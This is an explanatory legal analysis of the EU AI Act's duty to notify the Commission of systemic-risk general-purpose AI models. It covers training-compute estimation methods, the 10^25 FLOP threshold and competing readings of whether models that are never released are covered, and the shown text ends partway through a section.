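# The EU AI Act's duty to notify general-purpose AI models that are trained but never released

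## The duty to notify and the models it was written for

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that supply AI on the Union market. Most of its text concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. Chapter V covers the models underlying those products. Article 52, in that chapter, requires the company behind a very large model to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model exists or soon will. The company has two weeks to do so. The duty is fairly simple for a model that will be released to customers. But some companies train models that they use only in-house or abandon before release, and it is unsettled whether the duty applies to them at all.

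The first draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Chapter V, which contains them, was a late addition, and the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links it to the rapid spread of generative AI.

### General-purpose AI models and FLOP

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

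A developer cannot easily check its own model against words like "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the Guidelines") add a numerical threshold. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total number of these steps in training, called training compute, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples. It therefore reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. According to the Commission, 10^23 FLOP is typical for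 a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, and exceeding the threshold only creates an expectation that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text very probably qualifies, but a model trained with the same amount of compute does not if it can only transcribe speech. An unusually capable model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

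### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

The duty to notify applies to a much smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). In a Q&A on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, in Article 3(65), links them to "high-impact capabilities" and to effects on the Union market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

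A model can enter the class in two ways, both set out in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as the field advances, and the Commission has confirmed in the Guidelines that it has no fixed level of ability in mind. To make the standard workable, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the figure for counting as a general-purpose model. A processor running continuously at a quadrillion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach it, while ten thousand of them would need less than twelve days. Separate technical rules determine what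 a developer must include in the total.

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the first group, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Designation lets the Commission cover models that pose systemic risks but fall below the compute threshold.

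Only the first route carries a duty to notify, and in practice the duty is narrower than the Article's wording. Article 52(1) covers any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and a developer might conceivably match the best models in the world with less than 10^25 FLOP. Until it adopts further benchmarks, though, the European Commission recognises only two triggers. One is the compute threshold. The other is modifying someone else's systemic-risk model so heavily that the modifier becomes the provider of a new one, which the Commission's rule of thumb sets at more than a third of the original training compute. A developer that matched the best models while staying below the threshold would therefore have a systemic-risk model under the wording of Article 51 but, on the Commission's reading, no duty to notify. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

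The threshold may change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act (secondary legislation under powers the Act confers) when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported, from an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

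### Article 52 and the duties around it

Article 52 has six paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives in their current form. In substance:

1. A provider whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will, with the information necessary to demonstrate this; if the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model.
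2. With its notification the provider may present arguments that, exceptionally and because of the model's specific characteristics, the model presents no systemic risks.
3. If the provider fails to substantiate those arguments, the Commission must reject them, and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.
4. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, on the basis of Annex XIII, and may update the criteria there by delegated act.
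5. The provider of a model designated under paragraph 4 may ask for a reassessment, with objective, detailed and new reasons, at the earliest six months after the decision, and again six months after any decision to maintain it.
6. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets.

Notification brings a model to the Commission's attention, but Articles 53 and 55 impose the more demanding duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing,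 in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A provider that releases its model under an open-source licence is exempt from some Article 53 duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

### Who enforces, and which texts bind

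National authorities supervise many of the AI systems under the Act, but only the Commission has authority over general-purpose AI models. It acts through the AI Office, one of its own departments. The distinction between the Commission and the AI Office is mostly organisational, since under Article 3(47) any reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how it will evaluate models and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine.

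The texts that set out and explain the notification duty differ in legal force. The Act's articles are binding. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasoning at the start of the Act, are not binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, as the website euaiact.com explains in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Guidelines do not bind providers either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the Guidelines, so a company would be unwise to ignore them.

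The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document of July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs it can use the Code's measures to show how it complies. According to the official announcement, which EU Reporter (2025) carried, signatories would have a lighter burden and more legal certainty. But signing creates no automatic presumption of compliance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) points out, because the Code is not a harmonised standard (a technical standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of conformity). A company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance and should expect closer scrutiny.

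The Code only offers ways to meet the documentation duties in Article 53(1) and the risk duties in Article 55(1). The duty to notify comes from Article 52, so it applies to companies whether or not they have signed the Code, and they cannot fulfil it by following the Code.

Three of these texts bear on how early a company must notify, and they become more specific as their legal force declines. Under Article 52(1), which is binding, the two weeks start when the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112, providers can know whether a model would cross the threshold "before the training is completed", because training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. In the Guidelines, the European Commission reasons that since this planning comes before the main training run, providers should estimate their total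 compute before they start that run, and should notify within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. A company could dispute this last step without contradicting the Article, but it would struggle to argue that it had reserved the hardware for a run of several times 10^25 FLOP without knowing how much compute the run would use.

### Dates, and the 2026 amendments

The duties in Chapter V, including notification, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. During that first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with signatories of the Code and undertook to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines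 for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model that its developer finished in early 2025 but kept in-house does not get this extension, because it was not on the market.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the AI Omnibus. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the three model dates, although it moved other dates. The most closely related change is to Article 56(6), under which the Commission now assesses whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In making the assessment, it takes utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

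### Notice before training, a provider only on release

Suppose that on 1 March a company decides on a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, to begin on 1 April. On the Commission's reading, it must notify by 15 March, more than two weeks before training starts. The model does not yet exist, and the company cannot be sure it will work well enough to sell.

Article 52(1) places the duty on "the relevant provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, gives the definition in Article 3(3), under which a provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, "and places it on the market" under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the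 course of a commercial activity. The company in the example has not placed its model on the market by 15 March. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, goes further and concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

Even the European Commission describes the duty inconsistently in its FAQ. In one answer, it tells providers that they must notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", which would include a model with no planned release. In a later answer, it refers to notifying the AI Office about systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

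If a company plans to sell its model, the mismatch is only one of timing, because it files in March as the provider it expects to become by the autumn. A company that intends from the start to keep its model to itself will not become a provider later, and neither will one that files in March and scraps the model in June.

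## Estimating whether a training run will cross the threshold

The company in the March example estimated that its planned run would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission asks providers to make this estimate before the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities by training it on a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before pre-training, and fine-tuning (further training to specialise the model or improve its behaviour) may come after.

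*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the threshold. By then a company has usually fixed the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips. The estimate rests on little evidence, because companies rarely publish their schedules. Elsewhere, the study places the final decisions on compute three to four weeks before training.

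### Two methods of estimation

The annex to the Guidelines describes two methods and lets the provider choose. The architecture-based method starts from the model. A neural network learns through repeated passes over its data: a forward pass, in which it makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Training compute is the number of these passes multiplied by the operations in each. For large language models of the standard "dense" kind, the Commission accepts an approximation:

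C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token on the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four on the backward pass. D counts a token each time the model reads it. One of the Commission's reference models went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission entered about 10 trillion.

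In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the shortcut overestimates the total if P is the full parameter count, so the company has to go back to counting the operations in each pass.

The hardware-based method starts from the computers:

C = N × L × H × U

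N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak theoretical speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the company calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Run A is a hypothetical training run for a model with 400 billion parameters, using 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has reserved 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and expects 40% utilisation. Each chip would then deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the whole cluster 8 × 10^18. The run would take 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, and would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 15. The company knows this before training starts, so on the Commission's reading it cannot wait until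 day 15 to start the two-week notification period.

Utilisation is probably the hardest of the four quantities to predict. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applied the Commission's hardware method to each stage of training and estimated utilisation from measurements on small models. The estimates were about 85% for continued pre-training, 66% for training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. An hour on the same chip therefore added less than half as much compute in the first reinforcement-learning stage as in continued pre-training. The Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples, and a company that used 50% for a stage that ran at 85% would underestimate that stage's compute by about 40%.

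Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report the results of both methods, because a large gap between the two results suggests an error or a false declaration.

### What goes into the total

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Under Recital 111, this includes compute used for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Because methods change too quickly for a complete list, the Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude.

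| Use of compute | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of existing weights (parameter values) that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
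| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that yield only lessons for the researchers | No |
| Training the parent models used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Every operation counts the same, whatever the precision of the numbers. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers lets many chips do more operations per second, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations counted.

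Recomputing intermediate results is excluded, but a hardware estimate may include it unless the company subtracts it, because the chips are busy while they do it. The annex also excludes the compute for training reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, but it does not mention the compute for running them. *Thomson* counts this compute, adding the 32 chips that scored answers throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. This is the cautious reading, and it fits the Commission's general rule because the scores help to shape the model.

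The rules on synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A hypothetical Run B trains a 150-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth below the threshold. The company then has a 400-billion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens of text and uses the best tenth to replace weaker material in the training data. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter for each token, so this step takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds another 0.6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

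If only the text the company kept counted, the total would be 9.68 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission includes the rest because the developer had to generate all the samples to select the best. Run B would also stay below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^24, if the company made the synthetic text public, even though the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That makes sense for text a company finds on the internet, but less so for text it generated and published itself.

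Excluding parent models matters more for companies that keep models in-house. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose the model from Run A generated the training text for Run B. The 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the text counts towards Run B, but the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the Run A model does not. A company could therefore keep one very large model in-house and sell a series of small models distilled from it, each below the threshold. The Commission would learn of the large model only if the duty to notify covered it in its own right, or if the Commission found it by other means.

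Erben and colleagues warn that each such definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of counting compute. They recommend counting compute by default, with specific exclusions, which is broadly what the Commission did.

### The error margin and later monitoring

A company cannot estimate a training run's compute exactly in advance. The European Commission accepts any method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It also expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. With this margin, Run A's true total should be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the threshold. The range for Run B's original plan is 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold.

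Under the Guidelines, a provider compares its estimate with the threshold, not either end of the error range. A company that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 cannot subtract the 30% margin of error to avoid notifying. Nor does a company that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 have to notify just because the true figure might be higher. However, the Commission also writes that a notification may be due when a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The two tests can conflict when an estimate is close to the threshold. An estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 is below it, but if the error could go either way, the true total is almost as likely to be above the threshold as below it. A company in that position would be safer notifying. The whole range lies under the threshold only when the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

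If a provider's estimate is too low to require notification, the Commission expects it to monitor its actual and expected compute closely during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and to notify if the total reaches the threshold or is going to. For Run B, the timing of the notification depends on when the company decided to use synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If it planned to use them from the start, its first estimate should have been 1.04 × 10^25, since compute that "will contribute" counts too. If it decided halfway through pre-training, it knew from then on that the model would cross the threshold, even though training would not reach that point for weeks.

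The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later development by the same provider, before or after release. It therefore treats a model that receives further training as the same model, and each round adds to the compute total and could bring the model closer to the threshold. Counting compute used after release is hard to reconcile with the words "prior to deployment" in Recital 111, so a provider that crossed the threshold only by updating a released model could argue that the later compute falls outside the total. A company that uses a model only internally would have more trouble making that argument, because it would first have to show that its own use amounts to deployment.

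### How well compute stands in for capability

The main practical advantage of using compute as a proxy for capability is that a company can estimate it from a training plan, before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a compute threshold concentrates regulation on the companies with the most money. They consider compute the best measure available before deployment.

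Solid evidence links training compute to capability, at least for pre-training. The study reproduces Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. Compute also helps to predict average performance over many tasks. It does not reliably predict performance on any single task, which is a weakness in a law concerned with specific dangers, such as those to public health or security.

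The link between compute and capability has also weakened since the EU chose the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP three years ago would now take less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

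Developers have also moved some of the work to other stages. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the stage after pre-training. At that share, Run B would have crossed the threshold without any synthetic data. Post-training compute counts towards the total, but inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions, does not, even though a model can become more capable by reasoning at length or making many attempts. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that compensates with more inference compute.

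*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as further ways to stay under a threshold, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects on legal grounds that relying on a single number departs markedly from the technological neutrality of the Act's original design, which regulated AI systems according to the context of their use.

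Most of these criticisms concern capable models that stay below the threshold. They are a good reason not to treat low training compute as proof of safety, but they do less to undermine compute as a first filter. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient on their own. The Commission can designate capable models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them, and an unreleased model is much harder to discover than a product on sale.

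### How many models cross, and whether the threshold will change

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. Its estimates for the 33 ranged from 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 to 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3.

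Epoch AI rated only nine of these 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers had published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the 30% error the Commission allows a provider. The list would also miss any model that its developer never mentions in public. It includes one model that was still in training, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, because Meta had announced it.

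The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Most of those models will not match the most advanced models of their time, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities will be wrong increasingly often. Their providers can try to rebut the presumption, but they have to notify first.

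For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above that level. But 10^26 would not stay selective for long, because Epoch AI separately projects that the number of models above it will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, high enough to exclude Run A.

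The threshold should fall over time if the aim is to catch every model with a given level of ability, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level, but it should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to catch the leading models. Article 51(3) gives some support to lowering it by mentioning algorithmic improvements as a reason for an update. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models, so the case for raising the threshold seems stronger.

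No delegated act had changed the threshold by late July 2026. LexisNexis reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but a review need not lead to an amendment. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would take both Run A and Run B out of the presumption. Under the July threshold, the company behind Run B has to notify because its estimate is 4% over, a margin much smaller than the error the Commission allows in the estimate.

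## Whether a model that will not be released is covered at all

The company behind Run A can calculate before training begins that training its model will take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model is only for the company's own researchers, the rules on scope and definitions suggest that there is no provider and so no duty to notify the Commission. But the deadline in Article 52(1) and passages in two recitals suggest that the duty can arise well before any release, and perhaps without one.

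### Provisions that tie the duty to the market

The Act applies to models through Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based. The Act also covers AI systems through "putting into service", which includes a developer supplying a system for its own use, but it has no equivalent for models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, sets out the argument that a model used only internally therefore falls outside the Act. It goes on to argue that most such models are nevertheless covered when the company builds them into an internal system.

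Article 3(3) defines a provider as a body that "develops" a model, or that has one developed "and places it on the market" under its own name. Grammatically, the words about the market could apply only to the second half, in which case a company that merely develops a model would be a provider. The European Commission does not read it that way. In the first example in its Guidelines, the provider is a company that develops a model and also places it on the market. Article 2(1)(a) also leaves little room for the broader reading, because it limits the Act to providers that place models on the market.

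Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a model is placed on the market only if it is supplied on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A free download therefore counts, but a launch confined to the United States does not. In nearly all the Commission's examples, someone outside the company downloads the model, reaches it through a programming interface or cloud service, or uses a chatbot built on it. The one exception is a model used for certain internal processes.

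Article 3(63) reinforces the link to the market by excluding from the definition of a general-purpose AI model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Recital 97*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital, limits the exclusion to models used "for the sole purpose" of such activities. The Article does not include the word "sole", so a company whose staff used an unreleased model both for research and for drafting contracts could invoke the Article as written, but not the recital's version.

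It is also uncertain whether a model in training is "used" for development at all. On a narrow view, the exclusion covers an experimental model used to try out ideas, but not the future product while it is being trained. On a wide view, it covers every model until release. A model that is never released would then not have to be notified, however much compute went into it, because the duty applies only to systemic-risk models, which are a subset of general-purpose AI models.

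The other exclusion, in Article 2(8), is for "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model is on the market. Pistillo finds it unclear how much this exempts. Development typically runs from experiments and planning through pre-training to post-training, and the exemption could cover all of these stages or only some. If it covers them all, a duty that a company incurs by planning a training run seems to regulate activity that Article 2(8) exempts.

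The duty to notify arguably survives Article 2(8), though this is not settled. Article 2(8) exempts the activity of developing a model, and the duty does not restrict that activity. A company can still train any model it likes, as long as it notifies the Commission. Other parts of the Act also presuppose duties during development. Under Recital 114, providers of systemic-risk models should take measures along the entire lifecycle, which the Commission considers to start with the large pre-training run. If Article 2(8) suspended every duty before release, these measures would not be required until the lifecycle was well under way.

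### Provisions that point to an earlier duty

The two-week notification period in Article 52(1) can start before training ends, because a company that has reserved its computing resources already knows that the model will cross the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models and lets providers start engaging with the Office, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The recital describes this information as especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release.

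Recital 112 supports a duty to notify before release, but its reasons all depend on a later release. Notification cannot help the AI Office anticipate the placing on the market of a model that will never be released.

A less obvious argument rests on Article 54, which requires providers based outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union *before* they place a model on the market. Under a strict reading of Article 3(3), a company with its first model is not yet a provider at that point, but Article 54 already treats it as one. So "provider" in Chapter V can mean a company that is about to become a provider.

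The chapter's layout also slightly supports the view that the duty covers unreleased models. Article 52, titled "Procedure", is grouped with the classification rules, apart from the sections on providers' obligations. When recital 97 states that the obligations for providers "should apply once" their models are on the market, it might therefore mean only the obligations in those later sections. But this argument is weak, because the Commission counts Article 52 among the additional obligations for systemic-risk models.

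The broadest wording is also in recital 97, which states that systemic-risk models, "considering their potential significantly negative effects", "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Taken alone, "always" seems to cover the time before release and models that never reach a customer.

### Own use and prototypes in EU product law

"Placing on the market" is a term from EU product law, which covers goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The Commission's Guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on that law, for the term's meaning. The 2022 version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires that manufacture be complete and that there be an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in the product. The manufacturer does not have to physically hand over the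 product or charge for it.

Several of the guide's exclusions resemble situations that AI developers face. A manufacturer does not place a product on the market if it:

- makes the product for its own use, unless the law in question covers own use, as the EU directives on machinery and civil explosives do;
- transfers a pre-production unit for testing or validation while the unit is still in the stage of manufacture;
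- displays or operates the product under controlled conditions at a trade fair or demonstration;
- keeps the product in stock without supplying it to anyone.

By analogy, a developer does not place a model on the market by letting outside specialists test it before it is finished, or by finishing it and leaving it on its servers. If the company took a customer's order in March for the model from Run A, that would not place the model on the market either, because an agreement to supply something not yet manufactured is not enough.

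On this analysis, even a developer that is certain to release its model has not yet placed it on the market when the Commission expects notification. The Blue Guide can therefore show that a model has not yet been placed on the market, but not whether the duty to notify applies before then.

The guide does show that product law usually requires a manufacturer to complete the design, the risk assessment and the technical file by the time the product goes on the market. These are conditions for entering the market, so a manufacturer that abandons a prototype with half a technical file has broken no rule. The deadline in Article 52(1), by contrast, depends on what the company knows about compute, regardless of the release date.

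The guide also fits models poorly in some respects. It applies "placing on the market" to each unit of a product, such as a single washing machine, while the Commission treats a model as one thing throughout its lifecycle. Because development of a model often continues after release, it is also hard to say when its manufacture is complete.

The guide is inconsistent about products made for own use. The law firm Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) points out that the guide keeps the old exclusion for these products but adds an example in which a manufacturer apparently places products on the market by supplying them to its own employees. An AI company whose staff work with an unreleased model could fall under either the exclusion or the example.

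Another law firm, Noerr, argues that the Commission claims legislative powers it does not have when it uses the guide to stretch a definition beyond the wording of the law and calls the result interpretation. Noerr's example is the guide's treatment of online sales, but a developer could make the same complaint about the Guidelines on AI models, which are no more binding than the guide.

### No duty before release

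The texts can be read in three ways. On the narrowest reading, the release reading, no duty applies until a model is on the Union market. This reading is supported by the plain wording of Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(3), a broad interpretation of the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63), and the word "once" in recital 97.

Lee and Chaudhry (2024) take this position on the scope of the Act in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, based on Articles 2(8) and 3(63). They wrote their chapter of the IAPP guide eleven months before the Guidelines appeared. It explains classification and the duties in Articles 53 to 55, but does not discuss the deadline in Article 52(1). The chapter is better evidence of how lawyers first understood the Act's scope than of how they would resolve the conflict over notification.

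Under the release reading, the words "will be met" still cover some cases. Suppose a company sells a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then plans further training that will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. Article 52(1) would clearly apply, because the model is on the market and the company is its provider and knows that it will cross the threshold.

Recital 112 is harder to reconcile with the release reading. It describes companies that know whether a model will meet the threshold before they finish training it, and an AI Office that learns of models before they reach the market. On the release reading, the Office would usually learn of a new model on or after the day of its release. The delay could be months. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

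The deadline also stops making sense if a company becomes a provider only when it releases the model. If Run A starts on 1 April, it passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 April, and the two-week notification period ends on 29 April at the latest. A company that released the model in October would become a provider more than five months after its deadline. To avoid this, the two weeks would have to restart on release, but Article 52(1) contains no such rule.

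A modified version of the release reading would keep the early deadline. When a company released a model, it would have to show that it had notified within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold. A company that never released its model would never have to show this, so nobody would need to investigate its plans. But if a company trained a model for its own use and later decided to release it, that decision would put it in breach for not having given a notice that nobody required at the time. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine on that basis.

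### A duty for developers who plan to release

On the intent reading, the duty applies to a company that trains a model in order to place it on the Union market, once the company knows the model will cross the threshold. The Commission's wording suggests this reading.

The clearest passage is in section 5.3 of the Guidelines, on the transition to the new rules. The European Commission expected providers to notify it by 16 August 2025 if, on 2 August, they had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market" after 2 August. The Commission thus calls companies providers even if they had not yet begun training. In a nearby paragraph with the same wording, it asks companies that expected difficulty complying to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply.

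This is strong evidence of how the Commission understands the duty, but it does not define who is bound. The passage deals with the first weeks of the new regime and does not expressly exempt companies that have no plans to release a model. The main passage on notification does not mention release plans.

The intent reading can also explain the inconsistency in the European Commission's FAQ between notifying "when developing" a systemic-risk model and notifying about models "to be placed on the EU market". A third answer limits the obligations to "providers placing such a model on the Union market". The three answers are compatible if "when developing" concerns only timing and the other two identify the models and companies covered. A company would then notify during development about a model it intends to release. The answers do not require this reading, but it fits them better than either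 alternative does.

The intent reading gives full effect to "will be met" and matches every purpose in recital 112. It has costs, however:

- "Provider" has to include a company that is not yet one. Article 54 is a good precedent for this.
- The research exclusion in Article 3(63) has to take the narrow view, so that a product in training counts as a general-purpose AI model. The recital's "sole purpose" helps, since a company that trains a model for sale is not pursuing research alone.
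- Article 2(8) has to give way to the more specific rule in Article 52(1), or else apply only to the development work itself and not to reporting on it.
- The test has no basis in the words of Article 52(1), which refers to what a company knows about its model and not to what it intends to do with it.

The last of these is the most serious. The Article sets a standard of knowledge for crossing the threshold but no standard for the likelihood of release. The Commission has inferred a condition about release from the definitions and recital 112. That seems to me a sound interpretation, but companies still have to guess how firm a plan to release must be.

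### A duty for every systemic-risk model

On the blanket reading, a developer must notify the Commission of any systemic-risk model, whatever the developer plans to do with it. The main support for this reading is the word "always" in recital 97. Article 51 also supports it, because it classifies models without mentioning the market. So does the last sentence of Article 52(1), which, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission designate any model "presenting systemic risks" that it has not been notified of.

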